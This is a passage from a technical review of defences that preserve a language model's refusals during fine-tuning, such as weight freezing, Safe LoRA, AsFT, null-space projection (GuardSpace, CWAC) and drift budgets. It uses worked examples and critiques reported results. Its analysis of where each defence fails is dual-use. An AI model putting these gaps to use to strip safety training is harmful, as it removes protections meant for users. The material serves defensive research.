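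A frozen layer always computes the same output from a given input, but changes to earlier layers can still alter that input. Fine-tuning can also change how later layers use the frozen layer's output, and Guo and colleagues located the damage from benign fine-tuning in the late layers.

Freezing selected individual weights instead of whole layers helps preserve safety, but fine-tuning can still do considerable damage even when half the weights are frozen. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze a growing share of the most safety-relevant weights in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning it. The average score for unsafe behaviour across direct requests and three jailbreaks (lower is safer) was 53.84 with nothing frozen, 33.95 with 10% of the weights frozen, 21.44 with 30% and 18.43 with 50%.

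### Staying near the alignment direction

Developers often release both a base model and the aligned chat model they made from it. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives an alignment direction:

d = W_aligned − W_base

Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference after fine-tuning. It projects the LoRA update into a subspace derived from d and discards the rest. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models fine-tuned on Alpaca at rank 16. Safe LoRA modestly reduced the share of answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, from 23.7% with plain LoRA to 15.7% in Llama-2-chat-7B, and from 82.5% to 63.0% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Because the projection happens after training, the model also has no chance to relearn any part of the task that the projection removes.

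Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the constraint during training instead. They split the update into a part along d and a part perpendicular to it, and penalise the size of the perpendicular part:

C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

L = L_task + λ · ‖(I − C)ΔW‖

If d = (1, 0) and the update is (0.3, 0.4), the part along d is (0.3, 0), the perpendicular part is (0, 0.4), and the penalty is 0.4λ.

The idea came from an experiment that measured how far the weights of three models could move in different directions before safety failed. They could move 13 times as far along d as along a harmful fine-tuning direction in Llama 2, 44 times as far in Qwen 2 and 67 times as far in Gemma 2. The paper describes the safe region as a narrow basin, long in one direction and steep at the sides.

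In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, with 1,000 examples each, of which 10% were harmful. The harmfulness score, here the percentage of answers that a classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged 35.5% after plain fine-tuning, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT. Average task performance was 63.1%, 62.2% and 65.6%, respectively.

AsFT clearly works in these tests, but the alignment direction d may not be the reason. If d is one long vector for each layer, a layer with 16.8 million weights has one unpenalised dimension and 16.8 million penalised ones. The penalty is then almost the same as a penalty on the size of the whole update, like L2SP. (If d is instead a square matrix of full rank, C is the identity matrix and the penalty is always zero, so the method depends on d having a lower rank.) The paper's ablation doesn't show whether the direction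 matters. Harmfulness stayed high when Yang and colleagues penalised only the part of the update along d, but that penalty leaves nearly the whole update unpenalised and would do little whether or not d was related to safety. They don't report the more useful control, which would penalise the whole update equally.

They also point out that harmful updates are almost exactly perpendicular to d, with an average cosine of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. Both angles are within half a degree of 90, as expected for unrelated directions in a space this large. There is no matching figure for benign updates. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the top alignment directions carried about half of the harmful learning in Llama-2, which is another reason to be cautious about treating movement along d as safe.

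Both methods need the base model's weights, which some developers don't release. Yang and colleagues offer a substitute that uses harmful data to find a harmful direction, then steers training away from that direction. Across five sizes of a news-classification dataset, it lowered average harmfulness from 14.8% to 9.0%, whereas the standard version lowered it to 3.2%. *CSULoRA* (2026) still uses the base model but softens Safe LoRA's correction. It preserves the part of the finished update that lies fully within the alignment subspace and shrinks the other parts gradually instead of deleting them.

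### From output directions to input directions

Another approach derives the constraint from harmful prompts, so it needs no base model. Li and colleagues first checked whether fine-tuning changes how a model represents such prompts. At each layer of Llama-2-chat-7B, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts with refusals from harmless exchanges. After LoRA fine-tuning, the accuracy of the same classifiers fell by more than 10% at every layer.

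Their method, SaLoRA, runs harmful prompts and refusals through the original model, collects each layer's outputs, and finds the main directions in which those outputs lie. With these directions as the columns of U, the layer computes

h = W′x + (I − UUᵀ)BAx

where W′ is the original weight matrix, adjusted so that the model starts out unchanged. The adapter BA can no longer write along the protected directions for any input.

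Suppose the only protected direction is (1, 0) and the adapter would add (0.5, 0.4) to the layer's output on some harmful prompt. SaLoRA adds (0, 0.4) instead, so the output still changes, but not along the protected direction. SaLoRA also blocks changes to the first coordinate on harmless prompts, where they might have been useful.

On the Alpaca test above, SaLoRA reduced unsafe answers to 3.5% in Llama-2-chat-7B and 31.7% in Mistral. Mistral's rate before fine-tuning was 47.8%, so SaLoRA must have done more there than preserve existing behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest that it strengthened the safety features while fine-tuning weakened others. Their calibration and test prompts both came from AdvBench, so this is a fairly easy test of whether the protection carries over to new prompts. SaLoRA also needed initial adapter weights computed from the task data. Without them, accuracy on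 commonsense questions was lower than with plain LoRA.

Null-space projection acts on a layer's inputs instead of its outputs. Let the columns of X be the inputs that a layer receives on the calibration prompts. Its outputs on those prompts stay the same if

ΔW X = 0

Ordinary training won't satisfy this equation, so the method replaces ΔW with ΔW P, where P is a matrix for which PX = 0. To find P, one computes XXᵀ and takes its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. If q is such an eigenvector, then

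‖Xᵀq‖² = qᵀXXᵀq = 0

so q is perpendicular to every calibration input. With these eigenvectors as the columns of Q, the projector is P = QQᵀ.

For example, suppose that two calibration prompts give a layer the inputs (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Then XXᵀ = diag(5, 0, 0), a matrix with 5, 0 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which give P = diag(0, 1, 1). If one row of the update is (0.4, 0.3, 0), projection turns it into (0, 0.3, 0). On the input (2, 0, 0), the original row would change the output by 0.8, but the projected row leaves it unchanged. On an unseen harmful input of (1, 1, 0), the original row would change the output by 0.7, and the projected row still changes it by 0.3. Projection removes the other 0.4, which comes from the direction the calibration inputs cover.

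### How far does the protection reach?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, build null-space projection into the model, so that each trained layer computes

h = (W′ + BAP)x

GuardSpace, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, also chooses which part of the original weights to train. For each layer, it ranks the components of the weight matrix by how much they contribute on harmful prompts. The adapter starts from the components that contribute least, and the others stay frozen.

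If every trained layer uses an exact projector, fine-tuning leaves the model's whole computation on a calibration prompt unchanged. The first layer's output stays the same, so the second layer receives the same input, and so on through the last layer. This is a far stronger result than keeping one projection nearly constant.

This guarantee has two practical limits. First, GuardSpace computes its projector from prompts, so the guarantee holds only until the model generates the first token of its answer. That token becomes a new input, and its activations may have components that the calibration prompts don't cover. SaLoRA partly avoids this problem by including refusals in its calibration data. Second, real activations may leave no eigenvalue at exactly zero. If 520 prompts have 20 tokens each, X has 10,400 columns, enough to span all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream in Llama-2 7B.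 Very small eigenvalues must then be treated as zero, so the outputs on calibration prompts stay only approximately the same.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K with different shares of harmful data. The harmfulness score is again the percentage of answers flagged as unsafe.

| Method | Harmfulness, no harmful data | Harmfulness, 10% harmful data | Harmfulness, 20% harmful data | Task accuracy, 10% harmful data |
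|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 14.4% | 20.8% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 28.0% |

GuardSpace has an advantage only when the training data contains harmful examples. On clean data, it was level with AsFT, and even plain LoRA did limited damage. Gaps of a few points mean little because the scores are noisy: LoRA's harmfulness was 34.0% with 15% harmful data, far below its values at 10% and 20%. GuardSpace's lead with harmful data is much too large for noise to explain.

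In the ablation, which used 10% harmful data, the projector alone reduced harmfulness from 56.0% to 5.2%, while freezing the safety-relevant components alone reduced it only to 52.0%. So the protection comes almost entirely from the projector. Freezing mainly helped task accuracy, which rose from 23.8% to 28.6%. Its small effect on harmfulness fits the weak results for SPPFT.

The projector covered unseen prompts better than the three-dimensional example suggests. By default, Zhang and colleagues build it from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations, and then test the model on different malicious prompts. Projectors built from two other collections, or from a mixture, also protected better than AsFT. The number of prompts mattered more than their source. Harmfulness was 24.8% with 120 calibration prompts and between about 4% and 6% with 220 or more.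 Apparently, harmful prompts share most of their input directions, and a few hundred prompts are enough to find them. However, the main comparisons don't include jailbreaks, which are the prompts most likely to produce inputs outside the covered directions. Peng and colleagues also project weight updates in one half of their combined method.

### Can curvature steer an update back?

Weight constraints rest on the assumption that an update is safe if it avoids the directions that matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this assumption gives false reassurance, because an update can start perpendicular to those directions and turn towards them during training.

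They define the sensitive directions with a matrix F of Fisher information (the sensitivity of the model's outputs to changes in its weights), computed on examples of safe behaviour. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of safety is roughly

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

so a step along an eigenvector of F with a large eigenvalue does much more damage than an equal step elsewhere.

The argument needs three conditions. A few directions must account for nearly all of F. The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss must start almost perpendicular to them. And the gradient must turn towards them as the weights move, at a rate that the researchers call γ. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the weights after a short training time t have moved by

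θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) Hg + terms in t³ and higher

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions. Under the third condition, the second term has a component along them that is not small.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let a be a weight the task uses and s a weight safety depends on. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − as. The slope along s is −a, which is 0 at the start, so the first step changes only a. Once a is positive, increasing s also lowers the loss. After a short training time t, following the gradient gives a ≈ t and s ≈ t²/2. If the safety loss is s², it is about 0.000025 at t = 0.1 and 0.0004 at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time therefore quadruples the drift in s and makes the safety loss 16 times as large.

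According to Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law, the loss of safety early in training grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴. They use this law to explain why a model can seem unaffected by fine-tuning and then lose its refusals quickly.

The law depends on strong assumptions. The proof assumes that the aligned model is already optimal for each safety skill, though Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions are enough. It also assumes that losses are smooth, that the weights stay close to their original values, and that training follows the gradient continuously, whereas real training takes finite steps and usually rescales them. Finally, it assumes that γ is above zero, and the claim that degradation is inevitable depends on this condition. Springer and colleagues didn't measure γ in a real model because doing so takes too much computation.

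The derivation of the fourth-power law also has a gap. The theorem on safety loss leaves out a remainder proportional to the cube of the update's size. The update grows in proportion to t, so the remainder may grow like t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The fourth-power law therefore follows only if the remainder is small for some other reason, as it is in the two-weight example.

Their experiments support the first condition more than the law itself. F had a few dominant eigenvalues in the models they tested. Under full fine-tuning, the overlap between finished updates and the sensitive directions separated dangerous datasets from harmless ones fairly well, with one exception, but under LoRA it did not. An overlap measured at the end of training also can't show whether the update turned towards the sensitive directions or pointed at them from the start. None of the main experiments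 tracks safety against t⁴.

In the theory behind SaLoRA, Li and colleagues argue instead that harmless prompts also activate the weights on which safety depends, so the first gradient already changes them. If so, curvature isn't needed to explain the damage. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction turns most in the first epoch, which seems to favour this account, but an epoch contains hundreds of steps or more, so a slow start over the first few would not be visible.

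### Does the argument apply if training projects every step?

The proof of Springer and colleagues' theorem assumes ordinary, unprojected training. In the two-weight example, suppose training instead sets the change in s to zero at every step. The slope along s still grows, but s never moves, so the safety loss s² remains 0. More generally, if no step has a component in a fixed sensitive subspace, the total update has none either, whatever the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. The drift described in the theorem then can't occur.

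A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions change. Suppose the safety loss is (s + a²/2)² instead of s². At the starting point, only s matters, so a projection computed there protects only s. Holding s at 0 while a grows to 0.2 gives a safety loss of 0.02², or 0.0004, the same as in the earlier example without the projection. Springer and colleagues account for this by making an exception for projections that continuously track the sensitive subspace. Their theorem shows that unprojected training fails under their conditions, but it doesn't show that a fixed projection must fail.

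They seem too harsh in citing GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues' method, as a defence that protects only the starting point. GuardSpace applies its projector throughout training, and the condition PX = 0 concerns the layer's actual outputs, not an approximation near the original weights. With an exact projector in every trained layer, nothing can change on the calibration prompts, so the sensitive directions for those prompts can't turn. Curvature could still steer the update into changes that affect unseen prompts, which the projector doesn't cover. In one run, Zhang and colleagues tracked ASR on HEx-PHI over eight epochs and found that it stayed close to its minimum with the projector but rose above 20% after six or seven epochs without it. One run can't rule out a later failure, but it shows no sign of the rapid collapse that the law describes.

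The argument is a bigger problem for methods that avoid sensitive directions only at the start of training, such as choosing training data by its initial gradients, but it also applies in part to penalties. Adding a penalty of 5s² to the two-weight model's loss changes the push on s to a − 10s, so s stays near a/10 and keeps growing as a grows. AsFT's penalty should slow this kind of drift but not stop it.

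### Changing the coordinates before freezing

Kim and colleagues think that freezing works badly because the ordinary coordinates of a weight matrix spread safety over many entries. Their alternative, WSR-Tune, rewrites the matrix before deciding what to freeze. It collects a layer's inputs H on harmful prompts with refusals and finds the directions in which they mainly lie:

HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ

W̃ = WU

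Each entry of W̃ describes how the layer responds to one of those directions. WSR-Tune computes how strongly the loss on the safety examples depends on each entry, freezes the share of entries it depends on most, and trains the rest.

Suppose a row of weights is (1, 1) and harmful inputs lie along (0.6, 0.8). The row's response to that direction is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Freezing the first weight doesn't protect this response, because training can still lower the second weight by 0.5, which reduces the response to 1.0. If we use (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) as the axes instead, the row becomes (1.4, −0.2). Freezing the first entry in these coordinates fixes the response to harmful inputs at 1.4, and training can still change the second entry.

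In the same safety test, WSR-Tune scored 14.67 by freezing 10% of the weights in its new coordinates. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights gave 33.95, and freezing half of them gave 18.43. This is good evidence that the choice of coordinates matters, but the comparison covers only safety, so it doesn't show how well the model learned the new task in each case.

WSR-Tune is closely related to null-space projection. Freezing every entry for an input direction would stop the update from responding to that direction, and doing so for all directions in H would give ΔW H = 0. Kim and colleagues freeze only the entries that matter most, which leaves more room for learning but gives up the exact guarantee. They also compute the coordinates once and keep them fixed, so protection remains weak for prompts unlike the safety examples.

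### Setting a limit on behavioural drift

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, limit how much the model's behaviour may change, without naming any weights to protect. They measure this as the average KL divergence between the original and current models' output probabilities on a general set of prompts, and set a budget δ before training:

minimise the task loss, subject to KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) ≤ δ

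For small updates, the divergence is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, with F now computed on the general prompts. Every direction u then has an efficiency, the task improvement it provides for each unit of drift:

η(u) = −gᵀu / √(uᵀFu)

Suppose F = diag(100, 1) and moving either of two weights by the same amount improves the task equally, so g = (−1, −1). The efficiency is 1/10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so for the same change in behaviour, moving the second weight improves the task ten times as much. The most efficient direction overall is −F⁻¹g, or (0.01, 1), which hardly moves the first weight.

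Computing this direction exactly isn't practical for a large model, so Yuan and colleagues tried a crude substitute. They trained selected layers near the bottom and top of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B and froze those in between. The training data gave only questions and final answers, although the models normally write out their reasoning. Full fine-tuning often improved performance on the target task but weakened reasoning and general ability, and LoRA avoided this only in some settings. Several choices of layers improved scientific reasoning or translation without these losses. Freezing layers can therefore protect some abilities well, despite SPPFT's poor results on refusal.

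The experiments cover reasoning and translation, not safety, so they don't show whether the method would preserve refusal. The budget counts only changes on the prompts used to measure it. If those prompts include no harmful requests, the model can lose refusal without using any of the budget, unless the loss also changes its answers to ordinary requests. Adding harmful requests would make lost refusals count toward the budget, but an average over many prompts could stay low even if the model completely lost refusal on a few.

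## Why might either constraint alone leave a gap?

Peng and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026) argue that neither constraint is enough alone, because each still allows some harmful answers that the other would prevent. Their method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), therefore projects some weight updates into a null space and penalises changes in selected activation features. They may well be right about many real fine-tuning runs, but their theory proves less than they claim.

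### Splitting the drift in two

The argument concerns a single layer with output

y = f(Wh)

where W is the weight matrix, h is the activation that enters the layer, and f is a function applied to each entry. Let W₀ and h₀ be the values before fine-tuning and W_t and h_t the values afterwards, for the same prompt. With ΔW = W_t − W₀ and Δh = h_t − h₀, multiplying out gives

W_t h_t − W₀h₀ = W₀Δh + ΔW h₀ + ΔW Δh

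The activation term, W₀Δh, is the effect of the changed activation through the original weights. The weight term, ΔW h₀, is the effect of the changed weights on the original activation. The interaction term, ΔW Δh, appears only when both have changed. Peng and colleagues drop it as second-order, which leaves

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀)

where f′ is the slope of f and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

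Suppose W and h are single numbers, f is the identity function, and fine-tuning changes W from 1 to 0.5 and h from 1 to 0.6. The output falls from 1 to 0.3. The activation term is −0.4, the weight term is −0.5, and the interaction term is +0.2, which add up to the change of −0.7.

If a weight constraint keeps ΔW near zero, the activation term remains, and the original weights pass on any change in the activations. If an activation constraint keeps Δh near zero on a set of reference prompts, the weight term remains. On an unseen prompt with activation h′, the weight change then adds ΔW h′, which can be arbitrarily large because nothing limits ΔW. Peng and colleagues combine the two cases in an upper bound:

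‖Δy‖ ≤ m · (‖W₀‖ ‖Δh‖ + ‖ΔW‖ ‖h₀‖)

Here m is the largest absolute entry of f′(W₀h₀), and the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. They conclude that both ΔW and Δh must be kept small. Their argument compares only the start and end of training, whereas Springer and colleagues' curvature argument considers the path between them.

### A model with two layers

A small linear model illustrates this kind of failure. It multiplies a prompt by a matrix A to get a middle activation, then multiplies that activation by a matrix B to get the output. Both matrices start as the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The first coordinate of the output is the refusal score, and the model refuses if the score is at least 0.5. The only calibration prompt is (1, 0), which scores 1.

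Suppose we freeze B, and training changes the upper-left entry of A from 1 to 0.2. The middle activation becomes (0.2, 0), B passes it on, and the score falls to 0.2. The model now complies, although B hasn't changed. Suppose instead that we hold the middle activation at (1, 0) and let B train. If the upper-left entry of B falls to 0.2, the score is again 0.2. With both constraints, B receives (1, 0) and returns (1, 0), so the score stays at 1.

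Combining the two constraints works here, but so would applying either one in both places. Freezing both A and B prevents the first failure, and holding both the middle activation and the output fixed prevents the second.

### Activations change because weights change

For a fixed prompt, fine-tuning can change an activation only by changing some weight that feeds into it, so if every weight stays the same, Δh is zero at every layer. The activation and weight terms are therefore not independent for a fixed prompt, though Peng and colleagues describe them as "two independent sources of safety degradation".

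Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, used nearly the same split to study why trained networks work on new data. They kept the interaction term and followed the change from layer to layer. Let δᵢ be the size of the change in the output of layer i, yᵢ that layer's original output, and Uᵢ₊₁ the change to the next layer's weights Wᵢ₊₁. Then

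δᵢ₊₁ ≤ (‖Wᵢ₊₁‖ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖) δᵢ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖ ‖yᵢ‖

The input is the same before and after fine-tuning, so δ₀ = 0, and any drift that later layers inherit comes from weight changes in earlier layers. Keeping every weight change small therefore limits the drift on every input up to a given length, even without an activation constraint.

This guarantee has little practical value for a language model. Neyshabur and colleagues proved it for plain layered networks without attention, and the bound grows with the product of the layers' norms. For 32 layers with a norm of 2 each, the product is about 4.3 billion, so a useful guarantee would require weight changes too small to learn much. But the result shows that a weight constraint can also limit changes in activations.

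Null-space projection gives a stronger result on calibration prompts, because it allows large weight changes. In the ideal case of GuardSpace, where every trained layer has an exact projector, nothing changes on those prompts. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proved the equivalent result for networks that learn several tasks in a row, with data from the old tasks in place of calibration prompts. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) derives it for a three-layer nonlinear network. In a transformer, this would mean projecting the update to every weight matrix and freezing the few remaining parameters. The activation term would then be zero on the calibration prompts even if training did not penalize it.

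The gap that Peng and colleagues describe therefore comes from constraining only some of the matrices, or constraining them only approximately. CWAC does the first, projecting only the matrix through which the MLP writes its output to the residual stream, and only in intermediate layers. In Llama-2 7B, this matrix holds about 22% of a layer's weights. Peng and colleagues chose it because everything the MLP computes passes through it, and leaving the other matrices unprojected gives the model room to learn. They acknowledge that attention also writes to the residual stream but consider its contribution less directly tied to the answer's content.

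In the two-layer model, this is like constraining B and letting A train. An activation penalty helps here because its gradient reaches every earlier matrix, including any whose updates the method does not project.

Similarly, an activation constraint that held the whole activation fixed after every layer would also hold the weight term at zero on the calibration prompts, because one layer's output is the next layer's input. LDIFS comes closer to this than ProCon because it penalises movement in any direction at several layers, while ProCon controls one coordinate per layer.

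### The interaction term

Projection makes the weight term ΔW h₀ zero by removing the update's response to the original activation. If training moves the activation by changing other matrices, the projected update can still respond to the shift, Δh. This interaction term, ΔW Δh, is the only way a projected update can affect a calibration prompt, though dropping it is reasonable if both changes are tiny.

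In the two-layer model, suppose training changes the lower-left entry of A from 0 to 0.8 and the upper-right entry of B from 0 to −1. For the prompt (1, 0), the middle activation becomes (1, 0.8), and the refusal score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The change to B meets the null-space condition because it has no effect on the original activation (1, 0). A penalty on the first coordinate of the middle activation would also be zero, because that coordinate is still 1. The whole drop in the refusal score comes from the interaction term, since neither the activation term nor the weight term changes the score.

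A coupled constraint can therefore fail even on its own calibration prompts if the activation half constrains only some coordinates. CWAC could fail this way because its penalty covers only 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of a large learned set. The rest of the activation can change, and the projection allows the MLP's output matrix to change along input directions that harmful prompts didn't originally use. The two changes may rarely combine so harmfully in real training, but Peng and colleagues don't measure the interaction term, so its size in practice is unknown.

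### What an upper bound can prove

The bound shows that drift is small if both ΔW and Δh are small, at least when the interaction term is negligible. It doesn't show that drift must be large if either of them is large. For example, if training doubles every entry of A and halves every entry of B, the middle activation doubles on every prompt, but the output doesn't change. In this case, the first-order formula incorrectly predicts that the score for the prompt (1, 0) will rise by 0.5 (an activation term of 1 and a weight term of −0.5).

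Some activation changes are also harmless because later weights map them to zero. *Keep Moving* (2023) analyses a linear network with one hidden layer, trained in experiments to classify the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. While the network learns the new digits, its hidden activations on the old ones can move anywhere in the null space of the old output matrix without affecting the old answers. Restricting that movement slows learning of the new task without making the old one more stable.

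This favours penalising selected features, as CWAC does, over penalising the whole activation, and is probably the best theoretical reason for coupling the two constraints. The unpenalised coordinates are harmless only as long as they have no effect through later weights, so a selective activation constraint needs some control over those weights. But that control would have to cover the directions into which activations might move, which a projector computed from the original activations doesn't do.

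### When the projection is only approximate

Real calibration inputs may leave no direction completely free, so Wang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its singular value, which measures how much of the inputs lies along it, is at most a set multiple of the smallest singular value. For ResNet-18, an image network, they set the multiple at 50, and the singular values of the accepted directions made up less than 5% of the total at every layer.

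Peng and colleagues use a fixed threshold in the same way. The proof in their appendix treats eigenvalues below the threshold as exactly zero, which is correct only if they are zero. Suppose the calibration inputs to a layer are (2, 0) and (0, 0.1), which give eigenvalues of 4 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the projection lets training change the second column of the weight matrix freely. A change of 0.3 there shifts the output on (0, 0.1) by 0.03, and a change of 3 shifts it by 0.3.

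Projection restricts the direction of an update but not its size, and the error grows with that size. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) therefore adds a penalty on the size of the trainable part, which closes the gap with a second weight constraint instead of an activation constraint. CWAC has no explicit limit on the size of the update, although the bound used to justify it requires a small ΔW.

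The choice of optimiser may introduce another error. CWAC's published algorithm projects the gradient, but the experiments use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step separately. Suppose a calibration input is (1, 3) and the projected gradient for one row of weights is (0.3, −0.1). A step along this gradient wouldn't change the output, since 0.3×1 − 0.1×3 = 0. But Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so with a step size of 0.01 the update is about (−0.01, 0.01), which changes the output by 0.02. Wang and colleagues avoid this by projecting the update after Adam has computed it. If Peng and colleagues projected only the gradient, as their algorithm describes, their updates didn't stay in the null space.

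Small errors can also build up. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) points out that an approximate null space disturbs earlier tasks, which makes the next estimate of the null space worse. Within a single fine-tuning run, an error in one layer changes the inputs to later layers, whose projectors were computed from the original inputs. An activation penalty is a sensible remedy because it penalizes the accumulated change, whichever matrix caused it.

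### Prompts outside the calibration set

Even when both kinds of constraint hold exactly, they can fail to preserve refusal on a prompt that wasn't used to compute them. In the two-layer model, suppose we freeze B, hold the whole middle activation fixed on the calibration prompt (1, 0), and require the update to A to meet the null-space condition. Training can still add −0.5 to the upper-right entry of A. That entry multiplies the calibration prompt's second coordinate, which is 0, so the middle activation stays at (1, 0) and the score stays at 1. An unseen harmful prompt, (0.6, 0.8), originally scores 0.6, so the model refuses it. After the change it scores 0.6 − 0.5×0.8 = 0.2, and the model complies.

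A projected update acts only through the part of an input that lies outside the directions covered by the calibration data. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives this analysis for models that learn tasks involving images and text, and keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the squared length of earlier inputs. If 1% of an input's squared length lies outside those directions, the part outside is 10% as long as the whole input (√0.01 = 0.1), so a large enough update can still change the output considerably.

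Peng and colleagues objected to activation constraints because an unlimited ΔW can have any effect on unseen prompts. The same objection applies to their own projection, except to the extent that unseen prompts resemble the calibration prompts.

Adding calibration prompts helps but leaves less room for learning. If we add (0.6, 0.8) to the calibration set, the two prompts span the whole plane, and the only update to A that meets the null-space condition is zero. *The Ideal Continual Learner* warns that the null space shared by all earlier data may also be empty in deep networks.

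The evidence from GuardSpace is more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found that task accuracy stayed stable as they added calibration prompts, so a real model apparently has enough dimensions to protect the common harmful directions and still learn arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues expect the protection to extend to unseen prompts only if the calibration prompts cover enough kinds of malicious request.

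CWAC may calibrate on fewer tokens than Zhang and colleagues' method, which collects a layer's inputs at every token of every calibration prompt. Peng and colleagues' notation for CWAC has only one column of inputs per prompt, which suggests that they use a single token position, though they don't specify which. If so, the weight matrix's output could change at the other tokens, and attention would carry those changes forward.

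Limiting the size of the updates protects unseen prompts as well. If the changes to A and B each have a norm of at most 0.04, the score of a prompt of length 1 can fall by at most 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04², or 0.0816, and (0.6, 0.8) stays above the threshold. But the limit also restricts learning on every input, including those from the new task.

### Which gaps can coupling close?

Combining the constraints can close the gap left by matrices that train without projection, provided that the penalty covers the activations through which those matrices would cause harm. It can also reduce the errors from approximate projection. The projection helps when the task loss outweighs the penalty, because training can't weaken it to improve task performance. These benefits mainly apply to prompts that resemble the calibration set.

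Coupling can't protect a part of the model that neither constraint covers. Suppose we add a third matrix, C, after B in the two-layer model. If C trains freely, it can cut the score on (1, 0) to 0.2 even if everything before it stays fixed. This matters for CWAC, which projects only intermediate layers, because Guo and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning causes damage mainly in the late ones. To prevent this, the activation penalty would need to extend to the last layers.

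Coupling the two constraints offers no guarantee for unseen prompts. It could still help if the penalised features respond to a wider range of harmful requests than the projector's input directions do, but this would have to be tested experimentally. The theory also does not show that the second constraint has to act on activations, since projecting every trained matrix, as GuardSpace does, addresses the same gap on calibration prompts. To show that coupling is needed, CWAC would have to outperform a full projection. Outperforming its own weight constraint alone would not be enough, because that constraint leaves most of each layer unprojected.

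## Does combining the constraints work in experiments?

The most direct evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who compared CWAC with versions that use only its weight constraint or only its activation constraint. The combination had the lowest average harmfulness on three of four models. However, the weight constraint provided most of the protection, and problems in the published figures make small differences hard to trust.

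### What CWAC computes before fine-tuning

CWAC starts by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on residual-stream activations from several layers of the aligned model. About 30% of the 100 million training tokens are ordinary web text, and the other 70% come from harmful prompts that the model refuses. For an activation x, the SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x′ = W_dec z + b

where TopK keeps the K largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and b to make the reconstruction x′ as close to x as possible. K ranged from 64 to 256 in the experiments.

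Peng and colleagues then use harmful prompts to pick the 100 features they consider most critical to safety, and record the original model's values for these features on held-out harmful prompts. They don't explain how they rank the features. Harmful topics and refusals occur together in most of the SAE's training data, so a feature that responds to explosives could easily look as important as one that responds to refusals.

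The weight constraint uses a separate null-space projector Π for each constrained layer. Π is computed from X, the inputs that the layer's MLP output matrix receives on harmful prompts the model refuses, with eigenvalues below a threshold treated as zero. In Llama-2 7B, this matrix has 11,008 input directions. If each prompt contributes one column to X, as the notation implies, 500 prompts can block at most 500 of them, which leaves most directions free for learning.

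### What happens at each training step

At every step, CWAC computes the ordinary task loss on a batch of training data. It also samples B harmful prompts, runs them through the current model and the SAE, and compares the 100 protected features with their recorded values. The total loss is

L = L_task + λ · (1/B) Σ ‖z_current − z_original‖²

with λ = 0.5. If two protected features start at 3 and 0 on a prompt and move to 2 and 0.5, the squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the penalty adds 0.625 to the loss. CWAC then computes the gradient, multiplies the part belonging to each constrained matrix by Π, and updates the weights.

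Unlike ProCon, CWAC runs harmful prompts through the model throughout training, so it doesn't rely on harmless data to detect a loss of refusal. But the TopK step can stop the penalty from reversing that loss. Suppose K is 2 and three features have scores of 3, 2 and 1, so the SAE keeps the first two. If fine-tuning lowers the second feature's score to 1.1, the penalty for that feature is 0.9², or 0.81. If the score falls to 0.9, the third feature replaces it, the second feature's value becomes 0, and its penalty jumps to 4. Raising the score to 0.95 wouldn't change the penalty, so the gradient no longer pushes the feature back up. The feature can recover only if something else changes, for example if the penalty lowers the score of the feature that replaced it.

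The paper also describes the projection inconsistently. In the main text, CWAC projects each weight update, but in the algorithm it projects the gradient and then takes a plain gradient step. This matters because the experiments used AdamW, which can turn a projected gradient into an update outside the null space. Each run had 15,000 steps (5,000 examples, three epochs, one example per step), so small errors could build up. The paper doesn't link to code that would show what was projected, and it doesn't report how far ΔWX was from zero after training, which could also have settled the question.

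### Does protecting features protect the refusal direction?

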